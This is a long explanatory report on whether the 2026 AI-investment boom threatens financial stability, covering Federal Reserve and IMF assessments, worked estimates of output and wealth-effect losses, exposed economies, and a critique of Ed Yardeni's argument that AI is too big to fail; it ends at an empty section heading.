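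The main exceptions were outside the banks. Hedge funds' leverage was at its highest since the data began in 2013, and most of it was at a few funds. Some of the private credit funds that had alarmed the BIS in June were still limiting withdrawals, and money continued to flow out.

For each report, the Fed also asks people who work in or study financial markets what worries them most. AI was the most common answer in the autumn, and the worries ranged from share prices and complex financing to cyberattacks carried out with AI. But the respondents thought that cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt would have the most severe consequences.

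The November report warns of high prices and poorly understood credit risks, but it does not forecast a systemic crisis. Its evidence on banks and households suggests that one is less likely.

Governor Michael Barr gave a speech on AI and financial stability three days later. He noted that it was his fourth speech devoted entirely to AI in a year (Barr (2026), *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*).

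Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Jerome Powell as Fed chair in 2026, announced a task force that summer to study how fast AI is spreading, how it affects the economy and what it means for the Fed's mandates on employment and inflation. Judge (2026), in *The AI Threat to Financial Stability*, objected that the announcement left out financial stability, which Judge calls the Fed's de facto third mandate. Judge acknowledges that the Fed had already shown some awareness of the danger. In April, Powell and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a meeting about the threat that advanced AI models pose to banks' cybersecurity, which is a separate problem from bad loans to data centers.

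Gomes (2026) made a related criticism in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*. He argued that the Fed has spent years relearning the dangers of underestimating inflation, and that complexity and financial innovation now pose a different challenge.

The November report partly rebuts this criticism, since the Fed evidently examined AI financing while Warsh was chair. It also supports Gomes's point about private credit, because the Fed admits that it can't measure the debt precisely. The omission from Warsh's announcement is weak evidence of what he privately thinks of the risk, but it meant the announcement gave investors no guidance on how he would respond if AI lending froze.

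### Schmid's question

In a speech on August 4, Jeff Schmid of the Kansas City Fed asked whether AI was becoming another "too big to fail". He said the industry's financing showed signs which officials needed to start discussing "on a macro level".

According to Reuters, Schmid described the commitments linking data centers, energy providers and communities as a circle, and wondered whether it was taking on too much debt. He asked, "if you get a spark that starts a flame, what happens?" He was talking about businesses and towns that may never have bought shares in an AI company, not about circular financing, in which money passes between AI companies and their suppliers.

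Suppose a utility borrows $1 billion to build a power station because a data center has agreed to buy electricity for 15 years. The county also borrows, for roads and a water system, and expects to repay the debt from the data center's property taxes. If the developer runs out of money halfway through building the data center, the utility still owes $1 billion. It may ask regulators to let it charge households more, and the county may have to raise taxes or cut services. The local harm could be serious even if the national financial system is barely affected.

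The answer to Schmid's question depends largely on the contracts. A utility has little to lose if it makes the developer pay for the power station in advance, but a lot to lose if it relies on a promise from a company with no profits. The Fed's November figures for banks' exposure include utilities that help finance advanced computing, which gives some support to Schmid's idea that the chain reaches well beyond technology.

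According to The Next Web, Schmid also wanted to compare AI with earlier booms and worried that such concentrated investment could spread one industry's troubles to the whole economy. He didn't predict a collapse or propose a rescue in either account. His phrase recalled the bailouts of 2008, but his remarks fit an earlier stage, when officials can still find out who depends on whom. He was speaking for himself, as presidents of the regional Fed banks usually do.

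The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* argues that the financial risks of AI investment go further than overpriced shares and may include lasting changes in the structure of the economy and finance. Regulators can notice a sudden crash more easily than slow changes of this kind.

### Officials who think the risk is contained

John Williams of the New York Fed was calmer. "I don't see this as a bubble kind of situation," he told Reuters on July 31, in the same month that Situational Awareness had to sell most of its holdings. He thought investors were trying to work out in real time how large the benefits of AI would be, which he called an almost intractable problem. Prices change as their guesses change, so big swings are to be expected even if nobody is behaving foolishly.

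Williams explains well why volatile shares need not signal a crisis. His confidence about debt rests on the borrowers' high earnings, and the evidence since then has been mixed. The hyperscalers still earn a great deal, and lenders continued to treat them as safe through October. But the $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees cited by the Fed are also claims on those earnings, and his argument about debt never applied to loss-making neoclouds.

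Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed conceded in August that the growth and size of AI investment looked "very worrisome" on their own, but she took some comfort from the fact that many of the industry's commitments were still only announcements. A company can cancel a data center before construction starts and avoid being left with an empty building. But suppliers and lenders may already have acted on the announcement. A chipmaker may have expanded a factory to meet the expected orders, and CoreWeave tells its investors to look at its backlog of deals. If customers cancel, their suppliers are left with the loss.

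Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, an investment firm and large private credit lender, compared AI with the housing boom before the 2007–2009 crisis. Housing investment peaked at 6.6% of GDP in 2005. In August 2026 the data-center buildout was less than half that size, but it was growing faster relative to GDP than housing had. If spending reaches 3.63% of GDP, the average in Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario, it will be a little more than half the housing peak.

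Size alone would not make AI as dangerous as housing was. In 2026 American banks had much more capital than before the 2007–2009 crisis, and far fewer households had borrowed because of AI than had once borrowed to buy homes. These facts are the strongest evidence for the officials who think the risk is contained. Those officials have less evidence about the private credit funds, whose AI loans the Fed could not fully count.

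## How much damage would a sudden halt in AI investment do?

A halt in AI investment would reduce output and employment even if no bank failed. The main estimates come from scenarios in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (October 2026), but news reports of those scenarios give very different figures for the damage.

### Three figures from one institution

Yicai reports that an unwinding of AI investment would lower world GDP by up to 0.4%, investment by up to 1.3% and consumption by up to 0.6% by 2028. EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Says Central Banks Must Weigh an AI Growth Slowdown* gives a loss of 1.1% for the world and 1.8% for the United States by 2028. The Chinese news site ifeng, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that world growth in 2028 would fall by up to 1.3 percentage points.

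All three figures are losses relative to the IMF's baseline, or main forecast, not falls from today's output. In the baseline, the world economy grows by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. If baseline growth is also 3.4% in 2028, a loss of 0.4% by that year would reduce average growth over 2027 and 2028 to about 3.2%, and a loss of 1.1% would reduce it to about 2.8%. The world economy would still grow in both cases, though some countries' economies might not.

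Yicai gives its figures in percentage points, but they can't all be points of GDP, because 1.3 points of lost investment and 0.6 points of lost consumption would add up to far more than the 0.4-point fall in GDP. They make more sense as percentage falls in investment and consumption themselves. Investment is a little over a quarter of world output and household consumption a little over half, so the two falls would together cut GDP by about 0.7% if they happened at the same time. That is still more than 0.4%, but each figure is a maximum, and investment and consumption may not fall furthest in the same year.

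ifeng's figure may also have a problem with units. A loss of 1.3 points of growth in 2028 alone would usually leave GDP more than 1.1% below the baseline by the end of that year. The IMF charts its scenarios by their effect on the level of GDP, so someone along the way may have turned a level into a growth rate. In that case 1.1% and 1.3% could be two measures of one severe scenario.

The 0.4% figure is too far from the others for that explanation to work. It probably covers a milder case, in which companies invest less and shareholders who have lost money spend less. In the worst case ifeng describes, AI or its profits fall short and investors lose confidence. US investment then drops, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. 김 (2026), in *IMF, 韓 성장률 3.3%로 상향*, a Korean account of the same forecast, adds tighter financial conditions, less capital flowing to countries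 in the AI supply chain, and losses on foreign investments.

The larger estimate also implies that the damage would spread widely. The United States produces about 15% of world output by the IMF's measure, which adjusts for price differences between countries. A 1.8% loss there would reduce world GDP by less than 0.3%. For world GDP to fall by 1.1%, the rest of the world would have to lose nearly 1% of its own output. Lost chip orders alone could hardly cause that, because most countries sell few chips, but falling share prices and tighter credit could.

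None of these accounts mentions failing banks or funds forced to sell everything. According to ifeng, the IMF emphasized that the worst case was not a forecast and did not say which of its AI scenarios was most likely. The other two scenarios are a productivity boom with low inflation and a boom held back by shortages of chips and other supplies.

An older estimate is close to the smallest of the new ones. The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (January 2026) cites an October 2025 scenario in which a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter finance reduced global growth by 0.4% relative to the baseline. The older figure measures growth, while the newer one measures how much smaller the economy would be by 2028, so their similarity doesn't show that the risk stayed the same. The BIS's model of overbuilding can't be compared with either figure, because it calculates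 the AI industry's surplus, not the economy's output.

The milder AI scenario would do about as much damage as the energy shock from the war in the Middle East, which the world economy was already absorbing. The IMF estimated that closing the Strait of Hormuz would have cut world growth in 2026 by 0.9 percentage points if nobody had found other supplies. Rerouted oil, extra production elsewhere and stockpiles reduced the loss to about 0.3 points, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The severe AI scenario would do more damage than the closure would have done without those supplies.

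### Lost construction and imported chips

The BIS cites estimates that AI investment contributed roughly one percentage point to US growth in 2025. If that investment stopped, the loss of growth could be smaller or larger than that, for two separate reasons.

The loss could be smaller because GDP counts only what a country produces. When an American company buys a $10 million server from Taiwan, investment rises by $10 million, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract, so US GDP hardly changes. If the company cancels the order, most of the lost production is in Taiwan.

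Suppose the five largest hyperscalers halve their capital spending from the $800 billion projected for 2026. For simplicity, assume that all of this spending goes to projects in the United States, with 68% going to computing equipment and the rest to buildings, as in Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus. Assume also that three-quarters of the equipment is imported, along with a tenth of the materials and machinery for buildings and power.

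| | Cut in spending | Lost imports | Lost US production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $273 billion | $205 billion | $68 billion |
| Buildings and power | $127 billion | $13 billion | $114 billion |
| Total | $400 billion | $218 billion | $182 billion |

The $182 billion of lost American production is less than half of the fall in spending, and just under 0.6% of GDP in an economy of about $32 trillion. Buildings and power account for under a third of the spending cut but most of the lost production, so electricians and builders would suffer more than one would expect from the spending totals. If their lost wages cost other businesses another 50 cents for every dollar of lost production, the total loss would be nearly 0.9% of GDP.

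The import shares are guesses, and the true loss depends heavily on them. Nvidia's chips make the shares harder to estimate, because they are made in Taiwan but much of their price is profit for a company in California. Customs officers may record a server as a Taiwanese export even though Americans earned much of its value. Fewer orders would reduce that income too, so the table probably understates the American loss.

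The loss of *growth* could be larger, because growth depends on the change in spending, not its level. If the hyperscalers' spending rises from $400 billion to $800 billion in a year, it adds about 0.6 points to US growth, assuming the same import shares. If spending then stays at $800 billion, it adds nothing the next year, so growth is 0.6 points lower even though no data center was canceled. If spending instead drops back to $400 billion, it subtracts 0.6 points, and growth is 1.2 points lower than the year before.

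The IMF's baseline forecast already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026). The IMF still expects the US economy to grow 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, so it evidently thinks other spending can make up for a gradual slowdown in AI investment.

American economic growth also depends on much besides AI investment. According to the April *World Economic Outlook*, growth slowed to an annual rate of 0.5% in the last quarter of 2025 because a government shutdown cut public spending, even though technology spending kept growing strongly.

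For the first few years, a halt would do damage mainly through lost spending, and less through lost productivity. IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026) reports that the IMF still sees only modest gains from AI in economy-wide data. Companies would also keep the models and data centers they already had.

### What shareholders would stop buying

People who lose money on shares cut their spending by a small fraction of the loss, which economists call the wealth effect. The annual drop in spending is roughly the value of households' shares, times the percentage fall in their price, times the cut in annual spending per dollar of lost wealth.

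The IMF's January article puts the value of the US stock market at 226% of GDP, up from 132% in 2001. The Federal Reserve's financial accounts show that foreigners hold close to a fifth of it, and charities and others hold some of the rest. If American households own three-quarters, directly or through funds and pensions, their shares are worth about 170% of GDP.

In *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021), Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated that each one-dollar change in stock market wealth changes annual spending by about 3.2 cents. They compared American counties where people owned many shares with counties where they owned few. The figure is low partly because the richest tenth of households own most of the shares, and rich people can lose a lot of money without changing how they live.

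| Fall in share prices | Households' loss, as a share of GDP | Lost spending per year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 34% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 68% | 2.2% |

These estimates assume a lasting fall in the whole market. The S&P 500 had recovered much of its autumn loss by December 1, so the sell-off probably had a much smaller effect on spending. Consumers usually take a year or more to fully adjust their spending. If they cut it by only 2 cents for each dollar of wealth they lost, a 20% fall in the market would cost about 0.7% of GDP, and at 5 cents it would cost 1.7%.

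Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and former deputy head of the IMF, estimated in The Economist in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households more than $20 trillion, about 70% of GDP, and reduce US growth by about two percentage points. Her estimate is close to the bottom row of the table, and it leaves out any fall in investment. It is much worse than the IMF's mild scenario mainly because she assumed a much larger crash.

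An AI slump could hurt the United States more today than the same percentage fall in shares did in 2001, mainly because of the wealth effect. A 10% fall in 2001 would have wiped out wealth worth 13% of annual output. At the ratio of share values to output that the IMF gave in January, it would wipe out nearly 23%. Lower share prices may also hurt the economy more than lower investment in data centers, since a lasting 20% fall in share prices does more damage in these examples than halving the hyperscalers' investment.

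If both happened together, the United States would lose about 1.7% of GDP, with 0.6% from lost investment and 1.1% from lost consumption. People would also buy fewer imported goods, which would make the loss smaller, while laid-off workers would cut their own spending, which would make it larger. The total is very close to the 1.8% that EconoTimes reports for the IMF's scenario, though this is partly luck because many of the inputs are assumptions. Still, the estimate shows that a loss of that size could happen without a banking crisis.

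### Which countries are most exposed?

Most of the production lost outside the United States would be in Asia. Taiwan and South Korea supply 62% of net trade in AI computing hardware, according to IMF figures reported by IANS, while the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net imports. The Taiwanese and South Korean economies therefore depend heavily on American and Chinese orders.

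The IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow 10.7% in 2026 and South Korea's to grow 3.3%, up from 1.1% in 2025. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier. Even without a crash, the IMF expects Taiwan's growth to slow to 4.3% in 2027.

South Korea's income from abroad has changed even faster than its output. 김 reports that the IMF expects the country's current account surplus, roughly what it earns from the rest of the world minus what it pays out, to jump from 6.5% of GDP in 2025 to 18.8% in 2026. If half of that increase disappeared, South Korea's net earnings from the rest of the world would fall by about 6% of GDP. Domestic spending would fall by less, because a surplus is money the country has not spent.

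GDP figures can miss this kind of loss. The IMF attributes the rapid growth of trade in AI hardware as a share of world GDP to higher prices rather than higher volumes. Suppose a factory exports a million memory chips at $30 each, and the price then halves. If it still makes as many chips, real GDP stays the same because it leaves out price changes, but the country earns $15 million less. Estimates of lost GDP therefore understate how much a fall in chip prices would hurt South Korea and Taiwan.

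South Korea is also more exposed to the energy shock than its growth rate suggests. Before the war, South Korea, Malaysia and Thailand each bought between 60% and 70% of their oil from the Persian Gulf, according to the BIS. Income from chip exports has been covering the higher cost of oil. If AI investment stopped while oil was still expensive, these countries would lose that income.

The IMF raised its forecasts for Malaysia, Thailand, South Korea and Mexico because they supply AI hardware, according to *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026). Neighboring factories and exporters of raw materials also earn money from Taiwanese and South Korean production, and they would lose some of that income in a slump.

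Europeans would lose more through their investments than through trade. If American shares fell by 20% and the dollar by 10%, as they could in the IMF's worst case, a German pension fund that had not protected itself against currency moves would lose 28% in euros on those shares. The weaker dollar would add to the loss, whereas in the worst months of 2008 the dollar rose and reduced foreigners' losses.

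Poor countries that import energy and make no computing hardware would lose few direct orders, and a slump might make their fuel cheaper. But many of them are already in trouble, and weaker world demand would hurt their other exports. The IMF calculates that 32 economies now account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April, so a shock that hit the technology exporters and the United States together would leave few others to make up for the lost growth.

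### Do the losses deserve the word "systemic"?

Comparing these scenarios with past recessions requires measuring all of them against the growth people would otherwise have expected. US output fell only about 0.3% from peak to trough in the 2001 recession, but the economy grew just 1.0% that year and 1.7% the next. Had it grown 3% in both years, output in 2002 would have been about 3% higher. The same calculation for 2008 and 2009, with normal growth of 2.5% a year, gives a shortfall of about 8%.

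On this measure, the United States loses a little over half as much in the IMF's severe scenario as it did in the slump after the dot-com boom, and less than a quarter as much as in the financial crisis. The comparison with 2001 is rough, because the September 11 attacks and several accounting scandals also hurt the economy in those years. The scenario's global loss of 1.1%, spread over two years, is also milder than either downturn. World growth fell from about 4.8% in 2000 to 2.5% in 2001, and world output shrank slightly in 2009.

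The modeled damage is smaller than that of the dot-com bust, which seems a little odd because the stock market is now much larger relative to the economy and AI investment is at least comparable to the telecom boom. Imported chips explain part of the difference. The smaller assumed fall in share prices may explain more, since the S&P 500 lost almost half its value between 2000 and 2002. By Gopinath's estimate, a crash that large today would do more damage through lost consumption alone than the total in the IMF's severe scenario.

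Under the 2009 definition, whether a loss is systemic depends on disruption to financial services, not on size alone. The mild scenario describes only an investment slump. The severe one comes closer because credit tightens. It would qualify if credit tightened well beyond AI, even if the total loss were smaller than in 2001.

The estimates are least reliable for that kind of event. In April 2008, weeks after the rescue of Bear Stearns, the IMF forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.8% in 2009. Its economists knew about the losses on American mortgages but did not foresee that lenders would stop trusting one another. An AI slump that froze credit in the same way could do several times as much damage as in the IMF's October scenarios. Banks have much more capital now, which makes such a freeze less likely, but the scenarios are still not a worst case.

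## Why does Ed Yardeni say that AI is too big to fail?

Ed Yardeni has worked as an economist and market strategist since the 1970s, and his firm, Yardeni Research, sells commentary to investors. Yardeni says his newsletter, QuickTakes, has more than 26,000 subscribers. Paying subscribers get five to eight notes a week, most of them short, with a definite view of where markets are heading.

Yardeni is best known for the phrase "bond vigilantes", which he coined in the 1980s. As the Chinese financial site JRJ explained in August 2026, the vigilantes are investors who sell a government's bonds when they think it borrows too much or tolerates inflation. Their selling pushes up yields, and the higher interest costs put pressure on the government to change its policies. In October, Yardeni applied the idea to companies that borrow to build data centers.

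He also tends to treat widespread fear as a reason to buy. In *Peak Fear?*, published in late August, Yardeni (2026) contrasted his optimism with the views of the investors Jeremy Grantham and Ray Dalio, who expects an American debt crisis, and argued that too much pessimism is usually good for shares. But from September 15 he advised readers to "Proceed With Caution", and in *US MARKETS CALL*, Yardeni (2026) thought the jump in the 10-year Treasury yield above 5% had proved him right.

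### The argument of October 17

Yardeni (2026) wrote the too-big-to-fail note with a colleague, Toby Hearst, for a series called *US MARKET CALL*. It came out on the Saturday after CoreWeave's bonds collapsed. Only the first part, headed "Bonds", is free to read, and it makes five claims about AI:

1. Lenders are charging risky borrowers such as CoreWeave and Oracle much more, which should "deflate the AI bubble without bursting it".
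2. If some of these debts go bad anyway, the "Godfathers" of AI and their protectors in the government will clean up the mess.
3. Money leaving AI bonds has gone into Treasuries and stopped the fall in their prices.
4. Tighter credit for AI companies probably won't cause a credit crunch across the economy, or a recession.
5. It may not even slow investment much, because shortages of labor and materials, along with local opposition, had already slowed construction.

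The note uses "too big to fail" in two senses: AI's private backers have too much at stake to abandon it, and the government would help them. Both senses apply to the AI boom as a whole. Yardeni calls CoreWeave and Oracle "dodgier" borrowers and accepts that some loans may go bad, so a default by one neocloud would prove him wrong only if nobody contained it.

### Can lenders deflate a bubble slowly?

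Yardeni was right that lenders were distinguishing between strong and weak borrowers. In the last week of October, when CoreWeave's bonds were deeply distressed, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, according to *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, closed $40 billion of debt financing in the same week.

It is less clear that lenders judge the risks well. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) describes an earlier scare that had passed by June. The developer Applied Digital then sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds at 7% for a data center that CoreWeave would rent, compared with 10% the previous November. By mid-October, the cost of insuring CoreWeave's own debt had more than doubled from its June level. CoreWeave had borrowed more since June and Treasury yields had risen, but its business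 was growing fast. Swings this large suggest that lenders respond to mood as well as analysis.

The earlier scare partly supports Yardeni's view, since credit tightened and then eased without a collapse. But it did little to restrain CoreWeave's borrowing. The company's debt, including leases, rose from $10.6 billion at the end of 2024 to $66.2 billion, according to *CoreWeave Faces a $10 Billion Debt Wall as Nvidia Rethinks Its Backing* (Faisal, 2026).

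Another problem is that the vigilantes have mostly punished neoclouds and developers, while the hyperscalers do most of the spending and can still borrow cheaply. Ma reports projections that the five largest hyperscalers will invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030. If these companies are overbuilding, higher yields on CoreWeave's bonds won't stop them. Yardeni's best reply is that shareholders can restrain the companies that lenders don't. Alphabet's shares, for example, plunged after it announced more spending.

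Whether credit can tighten gradually depends partly on when a company's debts fall due. CoreWeave has almost $11 billion to repay in 2027. Refinancing all of it at 15%, instead of the 9.675% it paid on its June bonds, would add about $580 million a year to its interest bill. CoreWeave's quarterly interest of $846 million is already more than twice its adjusted operating income, so the increase would hurt, but it would not be a sudden loss of funding.

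A sudden stop happens when lenders refuse to lend at any interest rate, and a small piece of bad news can cause one. Suppose a neocloud needs to borrow $10 billion for a year. Its lenders want $10.5 billion back on average, because they could earn 5% on safe bonds. If the company can't pay in full, it defaults, and after legal costs and hurried sales the lenders recover only half of its cash.

| Next year | Chance | Company's cash | Lenders receive at 13.3% interest |
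|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70% | $12.8 billion | $11.33 billion |
| Middling | 20% | $11.5 billion | $11.33 billion |
| Bad | 10% | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| Average | | | $10.5 billion |

Now suppose the lenders learn that a middling year would leave the company with $11.2 billion, not $11.5 billion. It would then default in a middling year too, and the lenders' average repayment would drop to about $9.4 billion. Charging more wouldn't help, because even if they demanded all $12.8 billion the company would have in a good year, they would get back less than $10.4 billion on average. So a cut of less than 3% in one forecast would leave the company unable to borrow, even at a high interest rate.

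Government bond markets can also seize up quickly. In September 2022, after a budget of unfunded tax cuts, investors sold British government bonds so fast that pension funds with borrowed money had to sell too. The Bank of England stepped in within a week, and the vigilantes got the policy reversed.

The best answer to this objection is that a company in trouble can often still borrow against its best assets. In early December, CoreWeave set terms on a six-year, $4.3 billion loan to buy Nvidia equipment for a contract with Meta. Lenders offered more than $8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). The loan's interest rate is three percentage points above a benchmark short-term rate, far below the roughly 15% yield on CoreWeave's bonds in October.

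The loan was so much cheaper because the lenders were judging Meta's credit more than CoreWeave's, according to *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A CoreWeave subsidiary owes the money, and Meta's payments go to the lenders first. This is the careful sorting of risks that Yardeni describes, but it leaves CoreWeave's ordinary bondholders in a weaker position, because they can count only on what is left of Meta's payments after the new lenders have taken their share.

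### Would the strongest companies pay for a rescue?

Yardeni compares AI's leaders to Michael Corleone in *The Godfather Part II*, who has too much at stake to let his brother Fredo ruin the family business. But Michael has Fredo killed, so the comparison may also fit an outcome Yardeni didn't intend. Strong companies could protect the AI business by letting a weak firm go bankrupt and buying its data centers cheaply.

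When the government rescued Continental Illinois, it protected the bank's creditors to prevent a panic. A private company that buys data centers out of bankruptcy has no such aim and no reason to pay more than they are worth. The data centers would keep running, but the bondholders could lose heavily.

Nvidia is the most obvious Godfather, although the free part of the note names none. It sells chips to CoreWeave and is the company's second-largest shareholder, with about 10%. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, describes another motive for Nvidia to support the neoclouds. In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (2026), he calculates that neoclouds and AI developers bought $47.5 billion of Nvidia's data-center products in its latest quarter, or 44% of the total. The hyperscalers bought the rest, but they are designing their own chips to replace Nvidia's. If the neoclouds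 failed, Nvidia would depend more on customers who want to stop buying from it.

Nvidia can also afford to help. Its net income for the quarter was $64.9 billion, about as much as all of CoreWeave's debt and leases. It could cover CoreWeave's 2027 repayments with roughly two weeks' profit.

Nvidia put another $2 billion into CoreWeave in January, and in August it announced a $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's campus in Ohio. In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there. The most that Nvidia might have to pay on its guarantees rose from $108.5 billion to $118 billion in one quarter, according to *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'* (박, 2026), a Korean report on the company's results.

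The conditions on this support are less reassuring. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), the guarantee for the Ohio campus takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds also depend on the customer finding money for the equipment and getting the data center running. These terms protect lenders to projects that have already started, but do little for a company that can't raise money in the first place, as happens in a sudden stop.

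Nvidia became more careful in November, while Jensen Huang was out of his job. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, promised to scrutinize customers and their plans more closely. The commitments to neoclouds had already fallen from $36 billion to $32 billion over the quarter that ended before Huang left. Even Huang had declined to promise CoreWeave a backstop, a pledge to cover losses or lend if other investors withdrew. Two days before Yardeni's note, he told Bloomberg that CoreWeave didn't need one because its "cost of capital is actually decreasing". The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt hit a record the same day, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia's Huang says CoreWeave needs no backstop*. Huang may have meant loans backed by strong customers' contracts, which cost CoreWeave much less than its bonds.

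A more basic difficulty is that Nvidia would be poorer when its customers needed help, which is the wrong-way risk that worries the IMF. If neoclouds and AI developers halved their purchases, Nvidia would lose about a fifth of its revenue. It has also promised to buy $390 billion of parts and manufacturing capacity from suppliers, equal to six quarters of profit at the latest rate. It normally turns those parts into chips and sells them, but in a slump it would have to pay for parts it couldn't use while lenders were calling on its guarantees. Rescuing several neoclouds under those conditions would be much harder than rescuing one in a good year, which Nvidia could easily do.

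The hyperscalers have a similar problem. Michael Hartnett, Bank of America's chief investment strategist, told Fortune in September that people called these companies magnificent partly because "they made magnificent amounts of cash and didn't spend any of it". He thinks this strength is now under threat (Pringle, 2026, *The economist who coined the phrase 'Magnificent 7' says the very thing*). By late October, Alphabet was spending more cash than it brought in, and Meta planned to raise $95 billion by selling shares.

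The hyperscalers are also major owners of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the rent these two companies pay them is supposed to help fund their data centers, according to The Globe and Mail's *Why the bursting of the AI bubble would be a much more worrisome event than many people think*. A hyperscaler that rescued either company would partly be giving its own customer the money to pay the hyperscaler's bills.

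Yardeni could reply that the hyperscalers are short of cash by choice, and would soon have hundreds of billions of dollars to spare if they stopped building. That is true, but stopping would itself cause the investment slump. A rescue paid for this way could save lenders while leaving contractors and chipmakers without orders.

CoreWeave did get help in December, though not from Nvidia. On December 7 it announced more than $9.5 billion of new money, including the loan tied to Meta's contract. The trading firm Jane Street, which has agreed to buy $6 billion of CoreWeave's services, paid $3 billion for new shares at $60 each and received warrants to buy more at $95. A new customer paid more than $1.5 billion in advance, and CoreWeave raised most of the rest by selling shares on the market. The company says it now has the money to carry out its existing contracts through 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026,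 *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027*).

This is fairly good evidence for Yardeni's view that people with a stake in AI will pay to keep it going, but the investors demanded generous terms. Cape Fear Advisors values Jane Street's warrants at $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion. If each $60 bought one share and its warrant, Jane Street paid only about $28 to $42 for the share itself. It was also investing in a company that still had cheaper ways to borrow, and that is easier than saving a company that has run out of them.

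Yardeni's "protectors in the government" also acted in November, when Nvidia's board cited "input from senior levels of the United States government" in reinstating Huang. *AI's First Bailout* (Vighi, 2026), a hostile commentary, treats this as a rescue. But the government didn't lend any money or guarantee any debt. The episode shows that the administration cares who runs Nvidia, but not that it would pay CoreWeave's creditors.

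### Treasuries, construction and the risk of recession

Treasury yields stopped rising in mid-October, as Yardeni said, and were a little lower in early December. He took this as confirmation that yields had risen mainly because the economy was growing faster than expected. That doesn't follow, because frightened investors would have bought Treasuries whether growth, inflation or government debt had pushed yields up.

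Big Tech's own borrowing may have been part of the cause. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* argued in early October that technology companies were borrowing enough to drive up interest rates. If they borrow less, the government faces less competition for investors' money.

Falling bond yields would soften an AI slump by making mortgages and other loans cheaper. The IMF's stress test combined an AI correction with higher bond yields, but Yardeni's argument implies that a correction would tend to lower yields, making that combination less likely. Another jump in energy prices could still keep yields high.

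His claim about construction assumes that money wasn't the main limit. Suppose developers want to build 100 data centers but can find workers and power for only 60. If higher interest rates reduce the number they want to 75, they will still build 60. Construction falls only if fewer than 60 projects remain worth financing. Nvidia's results support this claim. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter through October, 110% more than a year earlier. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, adds that the company raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70% to 75%.

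But if higher borrowing costs barely slow construction, it is unclear how they would deflate the bubble. The two claims are consistent only if the bubble consists mainly of share prices and speculative plans, and the data centers under construction are worth building. Yardeni may believe this, but the free part of the note contains no evidence for it.

The economists at Oxford Economics partly agree with him. They think a nationwide halt to new data centers is unlikely, and that a slower buildout would ease inflation and take some pressure off long-term interest rates.

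The Boston University economist Laurence Kotlikoff rejects the calm view. In his November 1 essay, he follows a chain of payments that starts with OpenAI. If OpenAI can't pay Oracle, Oracle can't pay the owners of its data centers, and those owners can't pay their lenders, which include banks, private credit funds and life insurers.

Kotlikoff is most worried about the insurers. Many life insurance and annuity policies let customers cash out early, and federal deposit insurance doesn't cover them. If customers heard that their insurer had lost money on AI loans, they might all try to cash out at once. An industry official privately told Kotlikoff that such policies were worth $6 trillion in 2008, and he thinks the total is now well above that. A run on insurers would spread AI losses far beyond technology. It would probably be slower than a bank run, because many policies charge customers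 for leaving early and state guaranty funds cover part of the loss if an insurer fails. Kotlikoff describes a real weakness, but doesn't show that insurers hold enough bad AI debt to set off a run.

Dean Baker, an economist who warned about the American housing bubble years before it burst, expects the damage from an AI crash to come through falling share prices and investment. In *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, Baker (2026) predicts that data-center investment will fall to very little and circular financing will collapse. He calculates that American shares, worth about $80 trillion, would lose around $40 trillion if they fell to their historical average relative to profits. Households would then cut their annual spending by about 3% of GDP, based on Chodorow-Reich and colleagues' estimate of the wealth effect. That would very likely cause a recession, even without a credit crunch.

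Yardeni answers that AI shares were already cheap by November. Yardeni (2026), in *Fed's Hawks Are Squawking*, noted that Nvidia's shares cost 11 times its expected annual profit, compared with 17.6 times for the S&P 500. This makes a fall as large as Baker's look unlikely, provided the profits arrive. If Nvidia's profits were half the forecast, its shares would have cost 22 times profit. Chipmakers' shares often look cheapest just before a slump, when analysts still expect the good years to continue.

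Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, disagrees with the phrase "too big to fail". According to TechStory, when asked whether OpenAI could ever merit a government rescue, he said "Definitely not", because AI companies are "not banks". Furman advises OpenAI part-time on labor issues, so he has no obvious reason to play down its claim to public help. His point holds for OpenAI considered on its own, but it doesn't settle what would happen if OpenAI's failure damaged the banks and insurers that had lent to its suppliers.

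### How Yardeni's view changed

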